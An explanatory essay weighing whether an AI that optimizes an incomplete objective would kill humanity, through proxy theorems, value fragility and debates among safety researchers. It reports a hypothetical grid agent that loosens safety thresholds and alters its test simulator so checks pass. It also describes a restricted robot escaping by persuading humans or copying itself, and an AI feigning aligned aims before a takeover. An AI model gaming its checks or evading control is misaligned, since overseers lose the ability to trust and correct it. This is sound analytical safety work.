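# Whether extreme optimization of incomplete objectives destroys the conditions for human survival

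## What is the claim that an incomplete objective would kill us?

The argument from incomplete objectives holds that a very capable AI system could kill every human being without hostility and without anyone intending it, because its designers gave it a goal that covers only some of the things people care about. As the system pursued that goal with great skill, the things the goal omits, including the air, food and temperatures that keep people alive, would change until nobody could survive. The argument combines the claim that whatever a goal omits tends to go to extremes with the claim that people die as a result. Mathematical results support the first claim under stated assumptions. The second claim depends on physics, biology and what people could do in response, so it needs separate support.

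The story of King Midas illustrates most of the terms needed here. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. The amount of gold is the *objective*, the quantity that an optimizer (a wish, a company or a machine) works to increase. Mathematically, it is a function of the state of the world. Midas also cared about food, which the wish left out, so the objective was incomplete. Researchers often call an incomplete objective a *proxy* because it stands in for everything a person really wants. Food is an *unmentioned variable*, a feature of the world that people care about but the objective omits. The *status quo* is the world before the optimizer acts, when Midas has some gold and a meal. The *optimum* is the best feasible state by human values, perhaps one with more gold and the same meal. Once his bread turned to gold, Midas was worse off than in either state.

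People often use proxies, such as counting steps because health is hard to measure. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth 2026) describes a university department that uses its publication count as a proxy for good research. At first, the count and the research improve together. But time is limited, and once the staff care only about the count, they stop asking whether a paper is original or significant. They publish many variations of the same paper, which raises the count while the research gets worse.

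Whether an optimizer of this kind leaves people worse off depends partly on where they started, as Neth shows with a small calculation. Suppose people care about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and the value of a state is x + y. Resources limit them to states where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20, and neither quantity can fall below zero. The optimum is x = y ≈ 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. An optimizer that maximizes only happiness reduces beauty to zero and raises happiness to about 4.25, which is then also the total. That is a loss if people started with 3 of each, worth 6, but a small gain if they started with 2 of each, worth 4, even though beauty is at its minimum and the total is well below the optimum.

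An argument about extinction therefore has to show that people would end up worse off than they are now, not just short of the optimum. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a similar complaint about the theory of AI risk. It often scores a system against the best possible outcome, which does not distinguish a system that helps less than it could from one that does damage. They instead count a system as harmful if people get less value than they would if nobody deployed it. Harm in this sense may still be trivial, as when a robot knocks over a vase.

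The computer scientist Stuart Russell stated the argument briefly in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), part of a discussion on the website Edge that began with Jaron Lanier's essay *The Myth Of AI* (2014). When a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, Russell wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution "may be highly undesirable". Russell qualified the claim with "often" and "may", and he did not mention death in that sentence.

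The word "often" is needed because the claim depends on a trade-off. If lowering an unmentioned variable frees time, matter or energy that can raise the objective, the optimizer has a reason to keep lowering it while any remains. Without that trade-off, it has no reason to change the variable.

Eight years later, Russell made the claim without hedging. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) writes that a highly competent machine and people's imperfect ability to specify their preferences are together enough to assure catastrophe, and that this is why the third wish made to a genie always undoes the first two. Catastrophe need not mean death, though. He describes a future in which machines take control while pursuing fixed objectives that conflict with human benefit, and people might survive that.

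### The argument in five premises

To reach the conclusion that humans die, the argument needs more than Russell's sentence contains. In full it runs:

1. The objective is incomplete: it leaves out some of what people care about.
2. Extreme optimization, which continues until hardly any available change would raise the objective further, pushes what the objective omits to extreme values.
3. Survival conditions are among the omissions. These are the ranges of temperature, air, water, food and light outside which humans die without protection.
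4. For at least one survival condition, the extreme value lies outside the survivable range.
5. Nothing stops the process first.

Premises 1 and 2 yield Russell's conclusion that the result may be highly undesirable. Concluding that it would kill us also requires premises 3, 4 and 5, any of which can fail while the rest hold. In Neth's department example, the omitted variable is originality, which people don't need to survive, so nobody dies. In the happiness calculation, beauty falls only to zero because the model allows nothing lower. How low oxygen or food could fall is a fact about the world that doesn't depend on the choice of objective. Midas's case satisfies every premise except the last. His food turns to gold, but in the myth the god takes the gift back and Midas lives.

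Evolution offers some support for premise 4. Marklund and colleagues point out that the human desire for oxygen matches the oxygen in the air because people evolved on Earth, and nobody chose the level. An optimizer that gives people no weight has no reason of its own to preserve that match. This shows that large changes would be dangerous, but not that the optimizer would make them.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a harder case than the department. An imagined electricity company puts a coding agent in charge of its grid software and rewards it for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent reduces outages by loosening the thresholds, which makes a catastrophic blackout more likely, and then alters the simulator so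 that the tests still pass. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, virtually any fixed objective defined on outcomes leads to a result worse than the status quo once the system is capable enough.

A blackout on that scale could kill a great many people and still leave most of humanity alive. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress that financial collapse, regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster does not by itself imply human extinction, because populations live far apart in differing circumstances and some could adapt. An argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, biological survival and adaptation would all fail. Survival conditions matter so much to the argument because a changed atmosphere would affect everyone, including people a blackout would not reach.

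Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish extinction from irreversible civilizational collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its say over the future but people may remain alive and prosperous. Many writers call all three *existential catastrophes*, meaning the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, so evidence for an existential catastrophe in this broad sense is not by itself evidence that anyone would die.

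Death as a side effect is one of several ways AI could kill us, and press accounts emphasize others. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* names two broad paths: humans turning AI into a weapon and humans losing control of it. The side-effect argument involves a loss of control, since somebody has to fail to switch the machine off, but it doesn't require an attack. It concerns an *indifferent AI*, one whose objective gives human survival no weight, positive or negative. The usual comparison is with people who cut down a rainforest despite having nothing against the animals in it.

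An indifferent AI must act on the physical world before it can harm anyone. Lanier stressed this in the essay that prompted Russell's reply, using the example of cheap, printable assassination drones. He argued that the danger in such a case comes from the device that does the killing, and that it makes little difference whether terrorists or an algorithm direct it. If he is right, control over machinery could defeat the argument at premise 5 even when the objective is badly wrong. But that control would have to be extensive, because in one version of the example the algorithm takes over 3-D printers and sends out the drones itself. Lanier set that version aside as speculative because no algorithm of the time was good enough.

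### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) formulate an extreme version, the hypothesis that humanity would die out if an optimizer pursued "virtually any goal specification" to its limit. They call it Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, deliberately define it loosely, and take no position on whether it is true. The word "virtually" must allow for at least two kinds of exception. One is a goal such as "shut down now", which leaves a machine nothing to keep optimizing, and the other is a goal that captures human values perfectly and so omits nothing.

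Kovarik and colleagues examine an argument for the law that differs somewhat from the five premises above. It begins with the difficulty of stating human values, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of fundamental physics. A misspecified goal then gives the system an incentive to disrupt the environment, since almost anything in it can serve as a resource. Extreme disruption kills people, because they depend on their bodies and surroundings. Finally, restrictions on the system fail if it is powerful enough. They illustrate this last step with a robot whose builders draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot might persuade a human to act on its behalf, upload a copy of its program to a nearby computer, rub out the chalk, or find a method nobody foresaw.

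The appeal to resources strengthens the case that the conditions for human survival would change. Russell's sentence concerns variables in general, but farmland, air and sunlight are things a growing industry could use. The claim that such disruption would kill us is still weakly supported. Humans depend on their environment, so some disruptions would be fatal, but the ones that best serve a given goal may not be among them. Kovarik and colleagues add that a system might wipe people out early to stop them from opposing it. This would make extinction more likely, but through deliberate killing rather than through an unmentioned variable reaching an extreme value.

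How alarming the law is depends on the order of its quantifiers. With G for a wrong goal and O for an amount of optimization, it could take either of two forms:

- **For every G there is some O** such that pursuing G with O leads to extinction. The dangerous amount may differ from goal to goal.
- **There is some O such that, for every G,** pursuing G with O leads to extinction. One amount is dangerous whatever the goal.

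Kovarik and colleagues define the claim in the goal-by-goal form. They call this the weak version because it predicts extinction only in the limit of extreme optimization.

Such a claim can be true but of little practical use. Every bridge would collapse under some load, but nobody avoids bridges for that reason, because the load may be far greater than anything that will ever cross. If the number of bridges is finite, there is even a single load that would break them all, which is the load that breaks the strongest one. Knowing that these loads exist doesn't help a driver, who needs to know how much the bridge ahead can hold and roughly how much the truck weighs.

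Similarly, the goal-by-goal law could hold without any AI ever endangering anyone. The dangerous amount of optimization might be more than any real machine could apply, and Kovarik and colleagues say that the law implies actual extinction only if arbitrarily powerful optimization is achievable. People might also increase optimization in steps and repair the objective whenever results began to worsen. A useful law would specify, for a particular objective, the amounts of optimization at which more stops helping, people would have been better off with none, and people die. There will be warnings if those amounts are far apart, but there may be none if they are close together.

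In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier (2025) argues that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. That uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it is not evidence that the breaking point is near.

The word "virtually" also implies that nearly all wrong goals would be disastrous, which is a stronger claim than that at least one would be. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves a claim of the weaker kind. If the set of feasible states is bounded, a catastrophic proxy of the sort it studies exists exactly when people place a very low value on some state in which no feature can increase unless another decreases. The result does not establish how often designers would choose such a proxy.

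Mathematics may not be able to settle the larger claim. Kovarik and colleagues list features that a model needs to be informative about their law. Among other things, an agent in the model must be able to dismantle virtually any part of its environment, and some outcomes must represent human extinction. They suggest that the danger, if it is real, might be undetectable with current scientific methods, because many existing models have no such outcomes and each added feature makes rigorous analysis harder. Neth's calculation has the same limit. In it, total value falls from 6 to 4.25, but no outcome represents human deaths. The link from lost value to lost lives has to come from facts about what human bodies tolerate and what a growing industry would do to the planet.

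## Does falling short of the ideal mean ending up worse than today?

No, a future can contain only a tiny fraction of the possible good and still be better than the present for everyone now alive. Discussions of AI often confuse falling short of the ideal with ending up worse than today, largely because of *value fragility*, the idea that a future intensely optimized for slightly wrong values would contain little of what people value. If the idea is right, humanity could miss out on almost everything it might have achieved because of a small mistake in an objective, but it would not follow that anyone would die.

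### Value fragility

The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals in detail. Human value has many parts, and he thinks some are so important that losing any one of them would make the future worthless.

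Yudkowsky's first example is boredom. A mind with nearly all human values, but without our dislike of repetition, might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time, everywhere it could reach. Another mind might know which feelings people enjoy most, but not that those feelings should be about something real. It would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without having done either. Yudkowsky also imagines an optimizer that values everything people value except conscious experience. It would make real discoveries, but nobody would be there to enjoy them. He doesn't know whether such a mind is possible. He claims that more than one omission is ruinous, but not that every omission is.

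Yudkowsky rejects the objection that any intelligent mind would get bored. He argues that most optimizers would explore only until they found a good option and would then repeat it. He considers the human craving for novelty for its own sake an accident of evolution. He states this position more than he proves it, writing that the full defense relies on 75% of his posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias* and would take too long to summarize.

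In each example, he finds the future dull or pointless compared with what it could have been, not compared with the world of 2009. His idea of a good future also doesn't require that people now alive survive to see it. He would welcome a galactic civilization of strange beings with pursuits he couldn't understand. His bad future, a universe tiled with paperclips, would certainly kill us, but only because the optimizer uses all the matter within reach, including ours, and the fragility of value doesn't establish that an optimizer would do that.

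According to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024), readers of Yudkowsky tend to conclude, roughly, that extreme optimization for a slightly wrong utility function tends to lead to "valueless/horrible places". (A utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is.) The difference between valueless and horrible matters here. A distant galaxy full of paperclips would not make life on Earth worse than it is now, but a galaxy full of suffering would make the world worse than it is today.

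The closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has seen is *extremal Goodhart*, a variant of Goodhart's law. A slightly wrong utility function and the true one mostly agree about familiar options, but they stop agreeing across the much larger set of options that a powerful optimizer searches. The highest score on the wrong function is then no evidence of an option's true value. We should expect the top-scoring option to be about as good as a random one, and a random arrangement of matter and energy is worth very little. As Carlsmith notes, the argument still needs an account of when and why the two functions stop agreeing.

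Carlsmith borrows the writer Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it doesn't matter which line a passenger takes, but farther along, one line ends in Richmond and another in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Stronger optimization is like riding farther, so a small difference in values may matter only when optimization is extreme. The more wrong the optimizer's values are, the sooner the difference matters. An AI that wanted only paperclips would produce nothing people value even if it made little effort, because it would be aiming at something else from the start. An AI with values close to ours would have to optimize much harder to produce a very different world.

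Fragility is also a claim about what an AI would do after taking over, not whether it would take over. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* critiques *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his institute colleague Nate Soares, and reconstructs its argument as follows: training gives AIs strange drives; the world they would most want is basically valueless to humans; superintelligent AIs could take over and get what they want; so the world ends up valueless. Fragility supports the claim about the world they would want. The takeover needs separate support, and Carlsmith thinks the usual argument for it applies about as strongly to an AI with perfect long-term values, because power is useful for almost any long-term goal. The reconstructed argument also concludes only that the world becomes valueless, so the book's title requires the further claim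 that nobody survives.

### Four possible futures

Survival and the value of the future can vary separately, which gives four cases.

| | Good by human values | Almost no value compared with the best |
|---|---|---|
| **People survive** | Humanity flourishes, and the future is near its best | Humanity keeps a small part of what it could have had |
| **People die** | Something that people would value replaces them | Nothing that people value remains |

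Survival with little could take many forms. In an online discussion of his work, Soares mentions humanity stuck in the solar system with primitive technology, a small future on an asteroid that an AI has turned into a computer, and a zoo run by aliens. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that people might get a small share of the universe's resources without confinement or primitive technology. Their lives could be much better than life today, or worse if the AI treated them badly, so survival alone doesn't determine whether people would be better off than they are now.

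Human moral theories can recommend outcomes in which people die and the future is good. Shulman argues that most forms of utilitarianism would, with unchecked power, call for outcomes ruinous to nearly all beings now alive. Classical hedonistic utilitarianism, for example, ranks outcomes by their total pleasure minus pain. It could rank an outcome very highly even if everyone died because their means of subsistence were taken and used for something that produced more pleasure. Soares describes a less extreme possibility in which an AI cares a little about something like humans and replaces humanity with an improved copy, which he still counts as killing us.

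If value is fragile and the AI in charge has slightly wrong values, both good futures in the table are unlikely. The other two remain possible, and fragility gives no reason to expect humans to die rather than survive with little.

Suppose the present world has a value of 1 and the best feasible future has a value of 1,000,000. If an AI takes the rest of the universe and leaves the Earth as it is, the result is worth 1. Humanity has lost 99.9999% of what it could have had, but is no worse off than today. If the AI also doubles the value of life on Earth, the result is worth 2, and people are better off than before. If it kills everyone and leaves nothing of value, the result is worth 0. These three outcomes differ by at most 0.0002% of the best future's value, but compared with the present, they range from twice as much value to none.

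The extremal Goodhart argument concerns the value of the future as a whole, and nearly all the matter and energy in that future lies outside the Earth. The total value could therefore be close to that of a random arrangement of matter while the Earth stayed much as it is. If the AI rearranged everything, including the Earth, the argument would imply human death, since a random arrangement would contain no living people. Whether an AI would leave the Earth alone depends on what it would gain by using it.

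A future can also score differently on the two scales when people survive and enjoy themselves. Carlsmith reads Yudkowsky's example of feelings without real objects as a world in which people live inside machines that give them ideal experiences. Yudkowsky thinks such a future has lost its value, while some of Carlsmith's friends would welcome it. They disagree about what is good, but both sides can accept that the people in the machines are alive.

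### Why some people call survival a catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept of existential risk in the early 2000s, grouped lost potential with extinction mainly because a civilization that spread from Earth through space could support vastly more people than have ever lived. He called the loss of those possible lives *astronomical waste*. Someone who gives future lives the same weight as present ones can therefore consider it a catastrophe if humanity lives comfortably but never leaves Earth, even if nobody there feels that anything is missing.

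How much such a humanity has lost depends on how hard it is to reach a future near the best, a question the philosopher William MacAskill takes up in his 2025 series *Better Futures*. One possibility is that the value of the future is the product of many separate factors, so that a low score on any of them lowers the total. If there are five factors and each is at half its best level, the future has about 3% of its possible value. Fully correcting one factor raises that to about 6%. If the other four factors are already at their best, correcting the fifth raises the value from 50% to 100%.

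Shulman objected that such extreme fragility weakens the case for trying to improve the future. It makes the possible gain look enormous, but it also implies that people who correct one factor will still get many others wrong. If a hundred factors are at half their best level, correcting one would double the future's value but leave it practically zero. MacAskill replied that this objection succeeds if there are a hundred factors but perhaps not if there are five, so efforts to improve the future may matter most when there are few factors.

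MacAskill also describes two ways a mostly great future could be easy to reach. Future people might converge on the best moral views and act on them. Or the correct ethical view might count many different futures as mostly great, for example because value has a low ceiling that many of them would come close to reaching. If the ceiling is low enough, good lives on one planet could already achieve a large share of the best possible value, and survival with only a small part of the universe would lose little. MacAskill warns against comparing such a theory with others by putting each on a scale from 0 to 100%, because less is at stake in 1% of a small total than in 1% of an enormous one.

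*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* models a designer who describes human values with some error. One theorem suggests that any nontrivial error leaves the description unable to rule out some catastrophic value functions. Another suggests that a larger error is acceptable when people regard more states of the world as perfect. A value function that causes no catastrophe in the paper's sense can still lead an optimizer to a result below the maximum, so in this model too, falling short of the ideal does not have to mean disaster.

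### The dispute over calling it death

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues that an AI with no concern for humanity would kill everyone, mainly while gathering resources. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that sparing people would take so few of an AI's resources that even a slight preference for doing so could be enough. Soares responded that he wasn't arguing with high confidence against a small future for humanity. He wrote that he hadn't thought much about the possibilities because the answer "doesn't much matter" beside "securing the cosmic endowment in the name of Fun". The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilization from Earth could reach, and Fun is Yudkowsky's term for what makes a future worth living in.

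One reader noticed that the post had argued that an AI would kill us, whereas Soares now seemed to be arguing that the outcome would be very bad even if it didn't.

Shulman wrote that most people care much more about whether they, their families and their society will be killed than about who controls the cosmic endowment. He argued that if someone doesn't believe nearly everyone will die, it is deceptive to say so in order to frighten people who care less about distant galaxies. Similarly, he wrote, climate activists shouldn't say that missing the latest emissions target will soon kill every human being. He added that Soares should take particular care to check the claim that nearly everyone will die, because it was so convenient for persuading people.

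Soares conceded that he shouldn't say humanity will die if he means that it will be stuck in the solar system with primitive technology forever, but he said he did mean death. He thought that kind of survival was unlikely, and he saw no plausible way for humanity to continue without first going through something he would call death, such as the destruction of everyone's bodies. He didn't think the possibility that aliens might later restore people from stored information was a reason to soften the warning. He also doubted that most people care mainly about themselves and those close to them, and guessed that those who say they do would change their minds on reflection.

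Soares offered no evidence for that guess, and the dispute over wording doesn't depend on it. Even if people came to care most about the cosmic endowment, losing it wouldn't mean they had died. Once he conceded this, the remaining disagreement was mostly about how likely survival is.

Several participants thought that whether humans would die or survive with little shouldn't affect what anyone does. Christiano said he hadn't studied the odds closely, partly because a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of billions of deaths would be unacceptable, and partly because he cares about building a flourishing civilization as well as avoiding death. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly argues that whether a takeover by misaligned AI has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction probably shouldn't change people's actions much, because in either case humans would lose power and the future would probably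 be much worse. This is a reasonable view about whether to prevent a takeover, but it doesn't support the claim that a takeover would kill us.

Loose wording confuses people. One reader of the exchange had assumed that nearly everyone in the field expected unaligned AI to cause extinction, and was surprised to learn otherwise. The reader then asked whether "P(doom)", the popular shorthand for the probability of an AI disaster, meant the chance of unaligned AI, of everyone dying, or of bad outcomes in general.

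An estimate of how many people an AI takeover would kill depends on what counts as killing. Another commenter's estimate excluded cases in which the AI freezes everyone's brain and revives them later, and cases in which everyone lives a normal lifespan but human civilization doesn't continue. In the second kind of case, the species could die out without the AI killing anyone.

### Is value really that fragile?

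Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the observation that Yudkowsky's examples of "slightly different" values each leave out an entire value, such as boredom or consciousness. A person who wrote human values down as a list could easily make that mistake by forgetting an item. A system that learned values from examples might instead get most of them roughly right and none exactly right, and people might still find the resulting future wonderful. Yudkowsky has said that small errors are ruinous too, and that if an exact description of worthwhile happiness began to mutate, the value of the resulting future would fall rapidly. But nobody can test how rapidly it would fall, because no such description exists.

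Current AI systems do learn from examples. Carlsmith points out that they first train on a vast amount of human writing, so they need to understand concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on. He thinks this understanding makes human-like motives more likely, though a system can understand a concept without acting on it.

Extremal Goodhart may also prove too much, as Carlsmith argues, because it applies to differences between people as well as differences between humans and machines. Two people rarely have exactly the same values, so by its logic each should expect a future optimized by the other to be nearly worthless. For example, classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians, who often have similar backgrounds and habits of thought, want as little suffering as possible and might be content with an empty universe. One person's values also change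 over time, so in the extreme case people couldn't trust even their own future selves with great power.

People may agree more after careful reflection, but Carlsmith calls that a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Still, he doesn't accept the bleak conclusion. He thinks many humans with such power would do far better than a paperclip maximizer, both at sparing other people and at making the future a good place to live. If he is right, either small differences in values do less damage than the argument suggests, or the damage is limited by something in human values that an AI may or may not share.

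In his critique of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that slightly wrong long-term goals lead to a nearly valueless world if an AI optimizes for them extremely hard. But he denies that AI motives must therefore be exactly right. He argues that developers need an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, not one they would trust to run the universe, and he thinks that kind of motive tolerates more error.

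He compares an AI refusing to take over with a program recognizing cats in photographs. The program can identify cats reliably without seeing them quite as people do. Asking it for the most cat-like image possible would be a much harder test, because the search would exploit flaws in its concept of a cat. Refusing to take over is more like recognizing a cat, because the AI only has to reject certain actions. Suppose an AI cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in training but differs in some unusual cases. It will still behave safely if the two match in the dangerous situations it meets.

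Carlsmith calls this his current best guess. An AI might find a route to power that its rules don't cover, or pretend to share its developers' aims until it had a chance to act. He thinks relying on powerful AIs with strange motives is extremely dangerous, even if it might work. Still, his argument shows that someone can accept fragility in Yudkowsky's sense without expecting every imperfect AI to cause disaster.

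A mathematical reply to fragility concerns what "slightly wrong" means. Let V be true value and P the proxy, and suppose that in every feasible state the two differ by at most ε. Let b be the best state by true value and p the state with the highest proxy score. Then

V(p) ≥ P(p) − ε ≥ P(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε.

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because p has the highest proxy score. Maximizing the proxy therefore gives a result at most 2ε worse than the optimum, however powerful the optimizer. Since the status quo can't be better than the optimum, the result is also at most 2ε worse than the status quo. Serious harm requires a proxy that is badly wrong in some states. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, the proxy's error is large in some states because it ignores beauty, which can be worth as much as 4.25.

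This reply gives more assurance about the total value of the future than about the survival of people alive today. On the earlier scale, the present world is worth 1 and the best future 1,000,000. If the survival of everyone alive today adds exactly 1 to the value of any future, a proxy that omits their survival but gets everything else right is never wrong by more than 1, or one millionth of the value of the best future. But if the matter keeping those people alive could add any value elsewhere, maximizing the proxy would mean taking it from them. They would die, even though the resulting future would be very close to the best possible.

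## When does optimizing an incomplete objective leave people worse off than before?

Optimizing an incomplete objective leaves people worse off than before when the loss in the variables it omits outweighs the gain in the objective. Neth's calculation with happiness and beauty is a simple case of the model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, omitted variables fall to their lowest possible values. Whether people are then worse off than today depends on how low those values are and how much people care about the omitted variables, and the assumptions specify neither.

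### The model

In the model, a human wants to improve the world but can act only through a robot. The human cares about L features of the world, so a state of the world is a list of L numbers. The value of a state, U, is a continuous function that rises whenever one feature rises and the others stay the same.

The features compete for a shared budget. A function C measures how much a state draws on that budget, and the state is feasible only if C is at most zero. C rises with every feature, so adding more of any good thing uses some of the budget, and giving some up frees budget for the others. Each feature has a lower bound, just as the amount of oxygen in a room can't fall below zero.

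The robot's objective is a proxy that depends on only J of the L features. Starting from the status quo, the robot moves the world through feasible states until the proxy reaches its highest feasible value, or keeps raising it forever if there is no highest value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing else about how the robot works, so their results apply to any optimizer that succeeds at this task.

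"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates its model with a website that ranks posts. The site's designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total value is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the model caps the sum of their squares at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. In the simulation, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same happens when the proxy contains any other pair of features.

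If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, those two features end at about 7.07 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1. The optimum is 5 for each of the four features, for a total of 20. A site that began with a total of 18 would end up worse off, but one that began with a total of 10 would end up better off.

### Why omitted features fall to their floors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 concerns the state in which the robot finishes. If the process converges to a final state, every feature that the proxy omits is at its floor there. The proof is by contradiction:

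1. Suppose that some omitted feature is still above its floor in the final state.
2. Lower it slightly. The proxy stays the same because it doesn't depend on that feature, but C falls, which leaves some of the budget unspent.
3. Spend what is left on a feature that the proxy includes. Since C is continuous, a small enough increase is affordable.
4. The proxy is now higher than it was in the supposed final state, so that state wasn't the maximum after all.

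This makes Russell's remark about extreme values precise, and it removes the word "often" by assuming that all the features share one budget.

Human value doesn't appear in the proof. Neth points out that the theorem therefore also covers a proxy that people use only because they think it is correlated with what they want. For the same reason, the theorem can't show that anyone is harmed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising and note that the final state may even be optimal. The theorem also describes only where the process ends, not how long the fall takes.

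### When can value fall without limit?

Their Theorem 2 concerns human value. For any level of value u, however bad, if U and C satisfy a certain condition, the optimizer ends with value no higher than u whenever the floor of an omitted feature is low enough. The condition is also necessary, because without it an optimizer can pursue some proxy to the limit while value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

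The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is *compact*, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world further and further in one direction must eventually lead to states that are either infeasible or have utility below u. People can't keep giving up one thing for another forever and stay satisfied with the trade.

In an example from Neth, x + y can be at most 5, value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Each unit of x that the optimizer gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much. At x = −100 and y = 105, for example, value is 110. Maximizing the proxy therefore also maximizes value, whatever the lower limits on x and y are.

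When the condition does hold, the proof extends the argument for Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that some state has the highest proxy score among all feasible states worth at least u. Lowering an omitted feature in that state frees resources to raise a feature in the proxy, which produces a higher score than any feasible state worth at least u can have. The optimizer finishes with a score at least that high, so its final state must be worth less than u. The floor only has to be low enough to allow the omitted feature to be lowered.

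Diminishing returns are the main reason to expect compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that compactness holds if, among other things, the value of spending a little more of the budget on a feature shrinks toward zero as the feature grows. Many ordinary goods are roughly like this. For example, a third car adds less to a family's life than the first.

The website example doesn't quite fit Theorem 2, though they present it as a case the theorem covers. The square of a negative number is positive, so pushing diversity below zero would use up budget instead of freeing more. With the proxy above, the optimizer would stop at zero diversity even if the floor were far lower, so value would never fall below 14.1. An optimizer lowers an omitted variable only while doing so helps its objective, and in a real trade-off the decline could also stop once it no longer helps.

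### Neth's objections

One of Neth's two complaints about Theorem 2 is that it doesn't establish that anyone ends up worse off, only that they would if some lower bound were low enough. The happiness and beauty example satisfies compactness, yet people who start with 2 of each gain slightly when an optimizer maximizes happiness alone. Neth attributes this to the lower bound on beauty, which can't go below zero.

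The other complaint is that compactness excludes any value function with a limit on how bad things can get. Suppose no state is worth less than some number m. Then every feasible state is worth at least m, including states in which some feature is arbitrarily low. The set of feasible states worth at least m is therefore unbounded, so it isn't compact. Neth considers this exclusion implausible, since a proxy can clearly do harm even if there is a limit on how bad things can get.

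To show this, Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all states in the same order as x + y. For someone who starts with 3 of each, the value falls from 0.9975 to 0.9859 after the optimizer maximizes happiness. The person is still worse off, but Theorem 2 no longer applies.

This objection matters for an argument about extinction because many people would score a world in which everyone is dead as the worst case, or close to it, since nothing that happened afterward could hurt anybody. On that scale, value can't fall without limit. It could if endless suffering counted as ever worse than death, but the argument from incomplete objectives is about dying. A theorem about unlimited loss therefore gives little support to the claim that an optimizer would kill people, even if that claim is true.

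Neth replaces compactness with two simpler conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one omitted feature is above its floor.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature is above its floor in the status quo, and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worth less than the status quo.

With Theorem 1, Minimal Balance implies that maximizing the proxy misses the optimum, and Actual Balance implies that it makes people worse off than they are now. Neth measures the two shortfalls separately. If s₀ is the status quo and s* is the state where the proxy ends up, then

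ideal loss = (highest feasible U) − U(s*)

actual loss = U(s₀) − U(s*).

The status quo can't be better than the optimum, so ideal loss is at least as large as actual loss. If actual loss is negative, people are better off than before.

Both conditions also require less agreement about how to measure value than compactness does. Minimal Balance requires only that people can identify the best states, and Actual Balance requires only that they can rank states as better or worse.

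Neth defends Actual Balance by arguing that the present world is at least somewhat well rounded. It may be far from ideal, but there is some reason for the way things are, and removing everything we forgot to measure would probably make it worse. That seems right for many features. But the condition comes close to assuming its conclusion, because it stipulates that completely losing a certain feature would be worse than today no matter what else improved, and Theorem 1 then implies that loss. The stipulation is hard to deny for breathable air. The harder task is to show that reducing the air would advance an AI's objective, and that the air could fall to a lethal level.

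### The example in numbers

Neth's example shows how much the outcome depends on the floor. The budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and value is x + y. Maximizing happiness, x, gives a value of 4.25, while the optimum is 6.64.

The ideal loss is therefore 2.40 wherever people begin, while the actual loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2), because the best state without beauty is worth 4.25. The ideal loss also limits how much value people should give up to discover and pursue their true values, if they could do so. Giving up as much as 2.40 would still be better than maximizing the proxy.

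If the floor on y is lowered to −10, so that the world can become ugly as well as plain, the optimizer continues past zero because each reduction in beauty still frees a little of the budget. It stops at y = −10 and x ≈ 4.32, where value is about −5.7. Compared with stopping at zero, beauty is 10 units lower and happiness is only 0.07 higher. People who began at (2, 2) lose 9.7 in value, whereas they gained 0.25 when the floor was zero.

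Even with a higher floor, optimization can be disastrous if value drops sharply as y falls. Suppose the floor is zero again, but x is a factory's output and y is air quality. Suppose also that people die when y falls below 1, and that a state without people is worth nothing. (This is why y can no longer be happiness, since nobody would be left to feel it.) The optimum is still 6.64, because the air there is well above the lethal level. The optimizer still pushes y to zero, which now kills everyone. Starting from (2, 2), the result is no longer a gain of 0.25 but a loss of 4, the entire value of the starting state.

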